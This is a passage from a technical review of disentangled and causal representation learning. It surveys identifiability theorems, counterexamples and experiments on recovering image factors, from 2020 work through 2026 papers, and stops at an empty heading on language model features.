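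No model with the small networks used in the earlier studies captured all seven factors, so the researchers built a deeper encoder and decoder. They trained 540 models without supervision on single images and 540 on pairs that differed in one factor, using a slightly modified Ada-GVAE. Of the models trained on pairs, 29% had DCI scores above 99%. The unsupervised models also reconstructed the scenes well, but their representations were entangled. These results are strong evidence that the adaptive method can work on complex images with correlations and hidden objects, as long as only one factor changes per pair. As in 2020, the researchers could identify the well-disentangled models without labels by their low reconstruction loss.

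Dittadi and colleagues then trained predictors to recover the factors other than hue from each representation, and tested them under three kinds of shift:

- **Hues new only to the predictor.** The encoder had seen all the hues, but the predictor had trained on one or four of them. More disentangled representations gave lower errors. The correlation was strong for boosted trees, which split on one coordinate at a time, and mild for neural networks, which can learn to combine coordinates.
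- **Hues new to the encoder as well.** The correlation was weaker.
- **Photographs of the real robot.** The models had trained only on simulated images, and disentanglement made little difference, if any.

The positive 2020 result on shifted training data is of the first kind, because the encoders had been trained on the entire data set and the test data was new only to the classifiers.

Adding noise to the encoder's input during training was simpler than disentanglement and helped more with unfamiliar images. It clearly improved predictions for new hues and real photographs. Models trained this way located the cube in the photographs with an average error below 5% along each axis.

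Some later work adapts the encoder to the new images instead. *Transferring disentangled representations* (2024) reports that fine-tuning preserves disentanglement when both data sets are synthetic, especially if they have factors in common. In *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025), researchers trained 20 Ada-GVAE models on pairs of textured sprites and then fine-tuned them on microscope images. The microscope images have no factor labels, so the researchers measured disentanglement on the sprites before and after fine-tuning. These measurements can show whether the models still separate the factors of the sprites, but they are only indirect evidence about the microscope images.

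### Missing combinations

People can imagine a blue banana without having seen one. Montero and colleagues call this ability combinatorial generalisation, and many researchers hoped that disentangled representations would support it. To test the idea, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, removed some combinations of factors from dSprites and Shapes3D, trained VAEs on the rest and asked them to reconstruct the missing images. They compared six kinds of unsupervised model, with three seeds each, under three conditions:

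- **One small region missing.** The models never saw, for example, small ellipses at certain angles in one corner.
- **A whole range missing.** The models saw squares on the left of the image and other shapes on the right, but no squares on the right.
- **Extrapolation.** The models saw no shapes at all on the right.

All the models succeeded in the first condition and failed in the other two, whatever their disentanglement score, but they made different mistakes. When the correct output was a square on the right, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, whereas more disentangled models drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training.

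None of these VAEs was perfectly disentangled, so the researchers also trained a decoder directly on the true factors. It failed in the same two conditions because it had never learned what to draw for "square" and "right" together. Since this decoder already had perfect inputs, training an encoder better, with pairs or labels, could not have helped.

Montero and colleagues then designed a task that requires recombination, in which the model must change one property of an image to match a second image. The model learned highly disentangled representations, but its average error rose from 50 on training images to 346 when a range of combinations was missing from training, and from 32 to more than 19,000 in extrapolation. The error did not rise when one small region was missing.

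In contrast to these failures, Träuble and colleagues found that one of their unsupervised models, trained on data in which size and viewing angle were strongly correlated, could reconstruct combinations absent from that data even though it mixed the two factors. Differences between test conditions probably explain much of the disagreement in this literature. *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) notes that earlier successes may have come from tests that left very few combinations out of training.

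### Predicting factors in unfamiliar images

Reconstruction tests a decoder as well as an encoder. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021), Schott, von Kügelgen, Locatello and colleagues tested the encoder alone by measuring how accurately models predicted the factors. They trained more than 2,000 models of 17 kinds, including the Ada-GVAE, SlowVAE and fully supervised networks. They used about 30% of each data set for training and the rest for testing.

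In one kind of split, the test images had new combinations of familiar values, while in others they had values between or beyond those seen in training. For the Ada-GVAE and other VAEs, the researchers froze the trained encoder and used labelled data to fit a small predictor to its coordinates. The table gives R² in percent, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

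| | Random split | New combinations | Values in between | Values beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, Ada-GVAE | 99.9 | 99.4 | 91.1 | 37.6 |
| Shapes3D, supervised network | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 48.9 |
| dSprites, Ada-GVAE | 86.6 | −1.4 | 73.4 | 51.2 |
| dSprites, supervised network | 82.3 | 33.1 | 83.1 | 57.7 |
| MPI3D, Ada-GVAE | 64.5 | −3.3 | 9.5 | −3.6 |
| MPI3D, supervised network | 99.8 | 34.7 | 26.3 | 18.3 |

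SlowVAE did not solve the problem either, with a result of −16.6% for new combinations on MPI3D. Part of Ada-GVAE's shortfall on MPI3D also appears in the random split, so its encoder had lost information even about familiar kinds of images.

How well an encoder handles a new combination depends heavily on the combination, as Shapes3D and MPI3D show. In Shapes3D, the floor, wall and object stay in roughly the same places, so an encoder can read each colour from a fixed part of the image. In MPI3D, every training image had at least one of the arm's two movements near the start of its range, and no test image did. The test images therefore showed the arm in positions the encoder had never seen.

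When a factor's value fell outside its training range, the models usually predicted a value closer to the training average. If only that factor was unfamiliar, they still predicted most of the others well. Supervised networks also showed this limited benefit of separation.

Schott and colleagues found a positive correlation (0.63) between DCI disentanglement and accuracy across the models trained without labels, but those models predicted less accurately than the supervised networks on the shifted test data. When the researchers gave the small predictor the true factors, some with reversed signs, instead of a learned representation, it reached an R² of at least 99% on every split. A predictor could therefore use the representation if an encoder disentangled the unfamiliar images correctly. The encoder fails to do so, and the identifiability theorems do not rule this out because they concern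 only the training distribution.

Researchers still disagree about how much disentanglement helps models handle new combinations of factors. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) says the early successes of disentangled VAEs were not robust across levels of difficulty. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) says the relationship is still debated, and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) calls it unclear, citing evidence that highly disentangled models can still fail when factors interact.

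## Causally related factors and partial recovery, 2021 to 2026

The 2020 theorem assumes independent factors, which are rare outside artificial data sets. If a robot arm presses a switch that turns on a light, for example, the arm's position and the light's brightness are related in every recording. From 2021, researchers proved recovery results for factors related in this way. Several guarantee recovery only of groups of factors, and some leave part of the representation mixed.

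### A block that every pair shares

von Kügelgen and colleagues wanted to explain why a common way of training image encoders works. A program crops or recolours a photograph, and the encoder learns to give both versions similar outputs. The researchers call the factors that never change between the versions content, and all the others style. Factors may depend on one another in any way, and content may cause style. For example, the kind of animal in a picture may influence the colour of its surroundings.

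Their theorem assumes that the generator is smooth and invertible with a smooth inverse, and that the factors have a density that is positive almost everywhere. Each style factor must change in some pairs, and small changes in every direction must be possible. The learner also needs to know the number of content factors, n. The encoder r outputs n numbers between 0 and 1, and training minimises

E‖ r(x_1) − r(x_2) ‖² − H(r(x_1)),

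where x_1 and x_2 are the two versions and H is the entropy, which is larger when the outputs are more spread out. Any smooth encoder that reaches the minimum satisfies r(x) = h(content) for some invertible function h.

The first term can be zero only if the encoder's output does not depend on style. If an output varied with hue at some point, it would also vary in a small region around that point. Pairs whose hue changes within that region have positive probability, so the term could not be zero. A constant encoder would also make the term zero, but the entropy term prevents this by favoring outputs spread evenly over their whole range. Contrastive learning, which pulls the outputs for two versions of an image together and pushes those for different images apart, approximates this objective.

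In the group version of the 2020 definition, we can treat all the content as one vector-valued factor and the encoder's n outputs as its group. The theorem then gives the required equation for that group, with h as the invertible function. It gives no equation for style, because the encoder has no outputs for it. If every pair shares size and hue, the outputs can mix the two in any invertible way.

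von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with five content and five style factors. A regression predicted content from the representation almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.98 in all four settings. The R² for style was 0.07 when all the factors were independent but 0.80 when content influenced style. The higher figure does not show that style leaked into the representation, because a perfect record of content also predicts whatever content influences.

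Recovery was less complete on rendered images of objects. When only positions changed between the images of a pair, the representation predicted the object's class perfectly and the background hue well (R² = 0.97). But it contained nothing about the spotlight's hue (0.00) and little about the object's rotation (0.29), although both stayed the same in every pair. An encoder that minimized the loss would keep all of the shared block, so the trained encoders lost part of it.

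Ordinary image alterations had even less predictable effects. With small crops alone, the representation predicted the background hue (R² = 1.00), but its accuracy in predicting the class was 0.14, no better than guessing among seven classes. Adding colour distortion raised that accuracy to 1.00. Background colour was probably enough to match two crops of the same image, so the encoder could match them without learning much else until the distortion made background colour unreliable.

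### Fixed shifts in a few factors

Recovering single factors requires changes that affect different factors in different pairs. Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022) studied such changes in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* without assuming that the factors are independent. In their example, an agent moves balls around. The factor values z can have any continuous distribution that covers the whole space. Each scene's later images are g*(z + δ_1), …, g*(z + δ_m). The shifts δ_1, …, δ_m are the same for every scene, and their sizes and directions are unknown to the learner.

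The learner chooses its own guess δ′_k for each shift and trains the encoder so that

r(g*(z + δ_k)) = r(g*(z)) + δ′_k.

If each true shift moves one factor, each guess must move one coordinate. Together, the guesses must cover all d coordinates, which rules out a constant encoder. The guesses don't need to match the true shifts.

Ahuja and colleagues first show that, under their assumptions, the composite map has the affine form c(z) = Az + v, where A is an invertible matrix and v is a constant vector. Subtracting the representation before a shift from the one after it gives Aδ_k = δ′_k. If the true shift δ_k changes only factor i and the guess δ′_k changes only coordinate j, then column i of A has a single nonzero entry, in row j. This holds for every factor, so each coordinate is a rescaled copy of one factor plus a constant. The 2020 theorem allows any smooth invertible change of scale,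 but here the scale must be linear because a given shift has the same size everywhere.

The affine step depends on a condition on the composite map, which the researchers present as a matter of regularity. The condition does more work than this suggests. Suppose that the only shifts increase size by 1 or position by 1, and consider the encoder

c(z) = (size + 0.1 sin(2π × position), position).

Increasing the position by 1 leaves the sine unchanged, so only the second coordinate changes, and increasing the size by 1 changes only the first. The encoder is smooth and invertible and fits every pair exactly, but its first coordinate mixes the two factors. The condition excludes wavy maps like this one by assumption. Data could also exclude this encoder if the agent sometimes moved the object by a different amount, such as 0.3.

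The guarantee is weaker when a shift changes a block of several factors at once. If the agent always changes both the horizontal and vertical positions of one ball, the learner can separate the balls, but the two learned coordinates for each ball may be linear mixtures of its horizontal and vertical positions. Overlapping blocks can remove this mixing, by the same reasoning as Shu and colleagues' intersection rule. If other shifts change the horizontal positions of that ball and a second ball together, the first ball's horizontal position is the only factor in both blocks, so the learner can isolate it. The learner has to know which shifts affect the same block, but not which factors the block contains.

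The researchers tested the method by measuring the mean correlation between factors and their matched coordinates. On artificial data with Gaussian factors correlated in blocks, the mean correlation was 0.99 for 6, 10 and 20 factors when every example underwent all the shifts. With one random shift per example, it fell to 0.88 for 20 factors. On images of two to four balls, it was between 0.975 and 0.994 when one position changed at a time. The balls' positions were independent in these images, so only the tests on artificial data show how the method performs with dependent factors.

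### When changing one factor changes another

Ahuja and colleagues use only the images just before and just after a shift. If the agent pushes a ball to the edge of a table, the ball may fall in a later frame, and a pair that includes that frame would show the fall as well as the change the agent made directly.

A robot arm pressing on a touch-sensitive light gives a simple example. Let z_1 be the pressure and z_2 the brightness, and suppose that

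z_1 = e_1 and z_2 = z_1 + e_2,

where e_1 and e_2 are independent outside influences, called noise variables. An intervention sets a factor from outside and replaces its usual cause, while the rest of the system works as before. The table shows what happens when e_1 = 0.2 and e_2 = 0.1.

| Action | Pressure z_1 | Brightness z_2 | z_2 − z_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Set pressure to 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
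| Set brightness to 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Set pressure to 0.7 and hold brightness at 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 |

Setting only the pressure changes both factors. Someone who tested the perfect encoder (z_1, z_2) this way would see both coordinates change and might call it entangled. The encoder (z_1, z_2 − z_1) would appear to pass, although its second coordinate mixes brightness with pressure. "Keeping the others fixed" in the 2020 definition therefore has to mean intervening on the other factors too, as in the last row. A researcher with a drawing program does this automatically by drawing the stronger pressure with the old brightness.

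The same problem affects learning from pairs. When someone sets either the pressure or the brightness, exactly one coordinate of (z_1, z_2 − z_1) changes. An algorithm that minimizes the number of changed coordinates will therefore select this encoder over the correct one and recover the noise variables e_1 and e_2 instead of the factors.

Brehmer and colleagues proved that the factors can still be identified from pairs. Their model draws the noise variables, computes the factors from them and renders the first image. It then intervenes on one randomly chosen factor, or on none, giving any chosen factor a new random value that does not depend on its causes. The other noise variables keep their values, and the model recomputes the remaining factors before rendering the second image. The learner isn't told which factor the model intervened on.

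The independence of the new value distinguishes factors from noise variables. After an intervention on brightness, the new z_2 is independent of the pressure, but the new z_2 − z_1 still depends on it. The second coordinate of (z_1, z_2 − z_1) therefore doesn't behave like an independently set factor. Using their lemma about real-valued variables, the researchers show that any model of this kind that exactly reproduces the distribution of the pairs recovers every factor, up to order and a coordinate-wise reparameterisation. It also recovers the causal graph, which records each factor's direct causes among the others.

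The theorem requires real-valued factors, and every factor must be the target in some pairs. An intervention must also remove all influence of the target factor's causes on it, which Brehmer and colleagues consider arguably the biggest mismatch with real systems. If the new brightness may still depend on the pressure, a model with the factors (z_1, z_1 + z_2) can fit the pairs equally well. The rest of the noise must also stay unchanged, which is a demanding requirement for real video because other things may happen between the two frames.

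The researchers built a VAE on this model and compared it with a version that uses the same pairs but assumes the factors are independent, much like the 2020 method. The table shows DCI disentanglement scores.

| | Causal model | Independent factors assumed | β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two artificial factors | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Rendered objects, three factors | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Robot arm and connected lights | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

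The version that assumes independence still identified the intervention's target in at least 96% of pairs, as accurately as the causal model. We would expect this accuracy, together with the mixed factors, if the encoder recovered the noise variables, but the scores alone can't prove that it did.

With the causal model, the researchers could vary the robot arm's coordinate alone, which moved only the arm in the decoded images, or treat the change as an intervention and compute its consequences, which could also turn on lights. The method worked reliably for up to about ten factors. It worked less well when the lights could only be on or off, which violates the theorem's assumption that factors are real-valued.

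### Intersections of partial views

Shared blocks can also arise without interventions, when several views of the same state each depend on only some of the factors. For example, a patient's X-ray, MRI scan and blood test each depend on different aspects of the patient's health. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied this setting in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*. They allow the factors to be causally related, but require each view to determine the values of all the factors it depends on.

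For any set of views, the shared block contains the factors that affect every view in the set. Yao and colleagues proved that encoders recover this block if they are trained to produce matching outputs across the views while keeping those outputs spread out. This extends the result of von Kügelgen and colleagues to more than two views and to different types of data. Yao and colleagues also proved that one encoder per view is enough to recover the shared blocks of every combination of views, if a set of switches selects the relevant coordinates for each combination.

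Their main example has six factors and four views:

| View | Factors it depends on |
|---|---|
| x_1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| x_2 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| x_3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| x_4 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |

The first two views share {1, 2, 3, 5}, and the first and third share {1, 2, 3, 4}. By the paper's intersection rule, the learner can also recover {1, 2, 3}, the factors common to both blocks. All four views together give {1, 2}. Factors 1 and 2 appear in every view, so every intersection contains both, and no intersection consists of a single factor.

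To isolate factor 3, the learner would have to remove {1, 2} from {1, 2, 3}. Yao and colleagues' rule for this requires the removed factors to be independent of the remaining ones. If factor 3 depends on factor 1, the independent part of factor 3 may be only its noise variable, as with brightness and pressure.

By Brehmer and colleagues' lemma, this rule holds when the remainder is one real-valued factor. It can fail for larger remainders, as the rotation that breaks the third step of the 2020 proof shows. Suppose two views depend on three independent standard Gaussian factors, z_1, z_2 and z_3, and a third view depends only on z_1. The generators of the first two views can undo a rotation of (z_2, z_3) by an angle of z_1, so the data are equally consistent with (z_2, z_3) and with the rotated pair, which depends on z_1 as well as on z_2 and z_3.

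The researchers compared their method with the Ada-GVAE on pairs that differed in a random subset of factors. Their method's DCI score was 0.42 on MPI3D complex, a variant of the robot-arm data, and 0.30 on rendered teapots. The Ada-GVAE scored 0.11 and 0.09. Their method's scores are still far below 1, the score for full disentanglement. The researchers suspect it did better than the Ada-GVAE because it doesn't have to reconstruct images, which is harder when the images are complex.

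In another experiment, the researchers trained encoders on two images and a caption together. A single training run matched earlier results that had needed separate runs, one for two images and one for an image with its caption. In the main version, the researchers specified which coordinates each combination of inputs shared, so this version tested the encoders more than the method's ability to find the shared blocks.

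### Recovering the block that interventions change

Pairs and simultaneous views both give the learner two observations of the same underlying situation. But often a researcher has only separate collections of images, recorded under different conditions. In *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (causal representation learning), Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) studied what can be recovered from such collections. The closest earlier results allow single factors to be recovered but require a demanding set of interventions.

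| | Closest earlier results | Block theorem of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Factors targeted by an intervention | One | One or several, not known to the learner |
| Influence of a factor's causes | Removed | May remain |
| Interventions on each factor | Two, in matched pairs | No pairing needed |
| Required differences | Each pair must differ almost everywhere | Together, the interventions must cover the block |
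| Samples | Independent | Independent |
| Number of factors | Known | Known |

The theorem uses the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of a probability density. (It has nothing to do with a disentanglement score.) Suppose an intervention changes how brightness depends on pressure. Every other part of the system has the same probabilities as before, so those parts cancel when we subtract the original score from the new one. The difference is

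∇ log [ q(z_2 | z_1) / p(z_2 | z_1) ],

where p describes the original dependence and q the new one. Its entries can be nonzero only for brightness and its cause, pressure.

The active block is the set of all factors that at least one intervention targets. The theorem has two main conditions:

- Every direct cause of a factor in the block must also be in the block. If an intervention targets the light, some intervention must therefore target the arm too.
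- At almost every point, the score differences from all the interventions must together span the block. This takes at least as many interventions as there are factors in it.

The learner trains an encoder and decoder that reconstruct the images perfectly and make the score differences zero outside m coordinates, where m is the size of the active block. Acartürk and colleagues proved that these m coordinates are then an invertible function of the active factors and do not depend on any other factors.

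The remaining coordinates have no such guarantee. If background hue is a third factor that no intervention targets, the representation (pressure + brightness, pressure − brightness, hue + pressure) is consistent with the theorem. Its first two coordinates recover the active block, but the last mixes hue with pressure. This representation does not satisfy the group version of the 2020 definition, because pressure affects coordinates in both groups. Von Kügelgen and colleagues recover the block that never changes rather than the one that does, and their result also does not guarantee unmixed coordinates for the other factors.

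The experiments used a simulated robot arm with six joints and two cameras. The first experiment met all the earlier assumptions and used an older objective for recovering single factors, so its results do not test the block theorem. The mean squared error ranged from 0.015 to 0.217 square radians across the joints. Acartürk and colleagues call this comparable to the error of RoboPEPP, a supervised system, when it is trained with labels for 5% of the data, or about 6,500 poses. With those labels, RoboPEPP was more accurate on four of the six joints, by a wide margin on one. With labels for 1% of the data, it was less accurate on all six. The causal method used no labels in training, but the researchers used 1,000 separate samples to set the scale of each coordinate before measuring the error.

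The second experiment used videos and the new block objective. Each collection of videos favoured movement of one joint, though the others moved too, and neighbouring frames were strongly related. The encoder had up to 32 coordinates, and the researchers designated six of them as the active block. The table shows how well (R²) a regression predicted the joint angles from the output of the 32-coordinate encoder.

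| | Six designated coordinates | All 32 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| With the block penalty | 0.61 | 0.67 |

The penalty moved much of the information about the joints into the designated coordinates, but the representation as a whole lost some of that information. The results come from a single random seed.

The videos targeted all six joints, so the active block contained every factor. In that case, the theorem guarantees only that six coordinates together determine the six angles, which can be true even if the encoder mixes all the joints. A high R² doesn't rule out mixing either, because the regression can undo it. A more informative test would leave some joints untargeted and check whether their angles affect the active coordinates.

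## Recovering factors without pairs, 2021 to 2026

The methods in the last few sections get extra information from pairs, several views, or collections recorded under different conditions. Another line of work uses only single unlabelled images and instead makes assumptions about the generator. The goal is usually still to recover each factor up to order and a coordinate-wise reparameterisation, as in the 2020 theorem.

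### Perpendicular effects

Gresele and colleagues proposed one such assumption under the name independent mechanism analysis. Column i of the generator's Jacobian, ∂g/∂z_i, lists how much each pixel changes when factor i moves slightly. They require any two columns to be perpendicular at every point, and measure violations by

C = E[ Σ_i log ‖∂g/∂z_i‖ − log |J| ],

where |J| is the volume of the box that the columns span. A box with given side lengths has the largest volume when its sides are perpendicular, so C is zero in that case and positive otherwise. Reordering the factors or rescaling each one separately does not change C.

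This requirement excludes many of the entangled alternatives that the impossibility theorem relies on. Suppose size and hue are independent Gaussians with equal variance, and the generator is linear, so that size and hue have effects a and b on the image. Suppose also that a and b are perpendicular. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives a generator with effects (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Their inner product is (‖a‖² − ‖b‖²)/2, so the rotated generator fails the requirement unless size and hue change the image by equal amounts.

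Gresele and colleagues did not prove that perpendicular columns identify the factors in general. In *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022) proved that they identify independent factors when the columns at each point also have equal lengths, given mild conditions on the distribution. Without equal lengths, they proved only a local result, that a known generator cannot change smoothly in the interior of the factors' range while keeping both its perpendicular columns and its distribution of images. They left open whether a quite different generator could fit the same data. In *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis*, Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2023) extended the framework to observations, such as images, that contain more numbers than there are factors.

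### A ball on a field

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, went further and allowed the factors to be dependent. They illustrate the difficulty with a ball on a field. We can describe its position by Cartesian coordinates (x, y), or by polar coordinates, its distance r from the centre and its direction θ. The two are related by

(x, y) = (r cos θ, r sin θ).

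The columns of this map's Jacobian are (cos θ, sin θ) and (−r sin θ, r cos θ), and their inner product is zero. So in both descriptions, changing each factor separately moves the ball in perpendicular directions. The 2020 definition takes the list of factors as given, so it provides no reason to prefer either description.

Statistical independence can sometimes distinguish the coordinates x and y from the polar coordinates r and θ. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, x and y are independent, but r and θ are not, because the greatest possible distance r depends on the direction θ. However, if x and y are independent zero-mean Gaussians with equal variance, r and θ are independent too.

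Simon and colleagues prefer factors whose values can occur in every combination, even if some combinations are rare. On a field 100 metres long and 60 metres wide, every x between −50 and 50 can occur with every y between −30 and 30. Polar coordinates don't meet this criterion, because the ball can be 45 metres from the centre along the length of the field but not across its width.

Which coordinates the rule selects depends on the shape of the field. On the bend of a running track, with distances measured from the centre of the bend, every distance between the inner and outer edges can occur with every direction along the bend, but some combinations of x and y lie off the track. The same rule therefore selects polar coordinates here. It gives a reason to prefer one description, based on where the ball can go, but that description need not match how people think about the ball's position.

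### The two identifiability results

Simon and colleagues prove recovery for dependent factors (their Proposition 2) under three main assumptions:

- The generator is invertible and has perpendicular columns. It is also real-analytic, so its derivatives at one point determine it nearby.
- Each factor has a bounded range, and all combinations of factor values are possible.
- There is no purely joint variation. This condition compares two generators that produce the same images. Let R be the matrix of cosines between the columns of one and the columns of the other at the same image. If, at some point, all derivatives of R with respect to single factors are zero, then all its mixed derivatives must be zero there too.

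Their Proposition 1 concerns independent factors, at most one of them Gaussian. The factors can have unbounded ranges, but the generator must stay well behaved as a factor approaches its extremes. This excludes polar coordinates around a point on the field, because changing the direction has no effect when the distance is zero.

The proof of Proposition 2 compares two models that fit the same data. After rescaling, the factors of each model fill a box, and the map between the boxes takes faces to faces and edges to edges. Along an edge, one factor varies and the others are at their extremes, so R must be a permutation matrix, apart from signs. The single-factor derivatives of R are therefore zero at a corner, where the edges meet. By the third assumption, the mixed derivatives are also zero there, so R is constant throughout the box. Each factor of one model then depends on only one factor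 of the other.

The result depends mostly on the third assumption. The earlier steps show that R cannot vary along the edges, and the third assumption extends this to the interior. Two models that meet the other assumptions satisfy the third exactly when they are already disentangled with respect to each other.

Without it, the conclusion is false. Let the field be a square, with x and y between 0 and 1, and define

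u = (2/π) arctan( e^(−ε cos πy) tan(πx/2) ),

v = (2/π) arctan( e^(ε cos πx) tan(πy/2) ),

with ε = 0.5. Every combination of u and v between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one position. Apart from positive multiples, the gradient of u is (1/sin πx, ε sin πy) and the gradient of v is (−ε sin πx, 1/sin πy). Their inner product is −ε + ε = 0, so u and v also have perpendicular effects. Yet they mix x and y: moving the ball straight up the middle of the field, from y = 0.25 to y = 0.75, raises u from 0.39 to 0.61.

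The assumptions of perpendicular effects and free combinations therefore allow at least two incompatible descriptions of the ball. The directions in which u and v vary are rotated relative to x and y by an angle whose tangent is ε sin πx sin πy. This angle is zero on all four sides of the square and positive inside. The third assumption forbids this kind of joint variation, but only by preventing a class of models from containing both descriptions. A class that contains (u, v) but not (x, y) also satisfies it.

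The example does not rule out recovering the factors from their independence, because u and v are slightly dependent when x and y are independent and uniform. But the proof of Proposition 1 uses the same condition on joint variation, so it does not settle the question Buchholz and colleagues left open.

### Experiments with flows and VAEs

Simon and colleagues tested the results on simulated data with three, six or nine factors. The factors were either independent or strongly dependent, but every combination of their values was possible. They trained 720 normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that maximise the probability of the data, half of them with the penalty C. All the flows fitted the data about equally well. The table shows average scores for six independent factors, with two kinds of VAE for comparison.

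| | Flow without penalty | Flow with penalty | VAE | β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation coefficient | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| MIG | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The penalty helps, and Simon and colleagues report similar results for dependent factors. The correlations were lower with nine factors, which they attribute to training getting stuck in distorted solutions. To reduce this problem, they added a term that keeps points near the boundary inside the expected range. This term requires some prior knowledge of that range.

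The penalty enforces perpendicular columns but not the condition on joint variation. Solutions like (u, v) therefore remain possible, and a high correlation does not rule them out. If the ball's position is uniformly distributed, the correlation is about 0.96 both between u and x and between v and y.

Each simulated observation contained only as many numbers as there were factors. Computing the full Jacobian at every training step took too much computation for images, so the researchers ran the opposite test there and weakened a β-VAE's tendency towards perpendicular columns in the decoder's Jacobian. Earlier theory had linked these perpendicular columns to the independent noise in a VAE's coordinates. Replacing the encoder's simple Gaussian with a more flexible distribution lowered DCI disentanglement from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D. This supports the older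 hypothesis that VAEs separate factors because of their independent noise. It is weaker evidence about perpendicular columns, since a more flexible encoder can differ in other ways.

### Factors that affect different pixels

*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) also defines factors by their effects, but several of its criteria depend on which pixels a factor affects. None of these criteria requires the factors to be statistically independent.

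Their strictest support-based criterion requires that no pixel depend on more than one factor. A looser one lets the sets of pixels affected by two factors overlap, as long as neither set contains the other. Recovery under this looser criterion also requires that the learned Jacobian have no more nonzero entries than the true one, and that effects do not cancel by coincidence.

The sparsity-based criterion counts the Jacobian's nonzero entries directly and requires the true factors to give strictly fewer than any coordinates that mix them. Suppose two factors affect ten pixels each and share three, so that their Jacobian has 20 nonzero entries. A coordinate that mixes them affects at least 14 pixels, even if their effects cancel in all three shared pixels. Replacing one factor with this coordinate raises the count to at least 24. If the factors share six pixels, a mixed coordinate might affect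 only eight, and the count could fall to 18. For factors that are single numbers, the requirement is sure to hold when each factor shares less than half of its pixels with the others.

These theorems recover subspaces because a factor may be a vector, such as all the properties of one object. Moving, enlarging and recolouring a ball change many of the same pixels, and a coordinate that mixes these properties still affects no other object's pixels. The affected pixels can therefore distinguish one object from another, but they do not necessarily identify the individual axes within an object. This is block recovery, which satisfies the group version of the 2020 definition if each object counts as one factor.

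Matthes and colleagues also require each factor to be irreducible, meaning it cannot be split into smaller parts that meet the same criterion. Suppose two objects each consist of two parts, and no two of the four parts affect the same pixel. A model could group one part of the first object with one part of the second and still satisfy the criterion. A factor that is a single number cannot be split, so in that case the theorems show that single coordinates can be recovered.

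The result can be coarse. In the running example, changing the coloured square's hue affects every pixel of the square, including the edge pixels that change with its size. The pixels affected by size are therefore a subset of those affected by hue, so neither support-based criterion separates the two factors.

Even whole objects do not always meet the criteria. Matthes and colleagues point out that shadows, reflections, transparency and partial occlusion violate the strictest one, while the looser one fails if an object is visible only through its reflection. In simulations with two to five blocks of factors, they penalised autoencoders for letting several blocks affect the same output. The penalty worked well when the overlap was small, but larger overlaps more often led to poor solutions.

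### Is the impossibility theorem wrong?

Simon and colleagues' result is compatible with the 2019 impossibility theorem, although they write that it "directly challenges the widely accepted impossibility result." The entangled alternatives in the theorem need not have perpendicular columns, so restricting the generator can exclude them.

Perpendicular columns are the kind of assumption that Locatello and colleagues had called necessary. The penalty builds the assumption into the model, and the real generator has to satisfy it too. Simon and colleagues also mention the need for such assumptions when they describe the earlier theorem. Their result contradicts the claim that unlabelled data can never suffice, which is stronger than what the theorem implied.

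### Checking the assumptions on images

It is harder to establish whether real generators satisfy the new assumptions. Simon and colleagues make perpendicular effects part of the definition of a factor, rather than a property to verify in a data set. This choice is coherent, but factors defined this way may not be the ones people care about, such as size and position.

Artificial images allow a direct check because their factors are known. When an ellipse in dSprites has its long axis running from lower left to upper right, moving it right brightens pixels along its lower-right edge and darkens pixels along its upper-left edge. Moving it up does roughly the reverse. The two effects are far from perpendicular, so the data set's position factors violate the assumption. Movements along the ellipse's long and short axes would satisfy it.

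The result of such a check also depends on how the image is recorded. Suppose two factors change the red and green values of a pixel by (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. If a different camera doubles the red values, the effects become (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose inner product is 3. The assumption then fails even though the scene and its factors are the same.

For photographs, researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. In *From Core to Detail*, Galperin and Köthe (2026) made the penalty C practical for images by computing only one randomly chosen column per image at each training step. They trained flows on celebrity face photographs, reduced to 28 by 28 pixels, and counted the coordinates that two runs with different random seeds had in common. Flows trained with the penalty shared about 121 coordinates, rising to 154 with longer training. The best VAE shared about 16, and flows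 without the penalty shared none. Some of the coordinates matched recognisable features, such as head pose and the direction of the eyes.

Reproducible coordinates need not be the true factors. By the same measure, about 653 coordinates were stable under principal component analysis, a linear method that finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance. On dSprites, the flows with the same penalty strength had a DCI disentanglement score of 0.07, compared with 0.25 for β-TCVAE. On Shapes3D, they scored higher than β-TCVAE, 0.52 against 0.42. Galperin and Köthe say they aim for reproducibility because nobody knows the true generator of natural images.

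Galperin and Köthe's experiments suggest a way to test the assumption. If the real generator had perpendicular columns, strictly enforcing them should not make a flexible enough model fit new photographs worse. The fit was best at a moderate penalty and worse at the strongest one, but they suspect that random error in their estimate of the penalty caused this decline. A fair test would need a more precise estimate.

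## Language model features, 2025 to 2026

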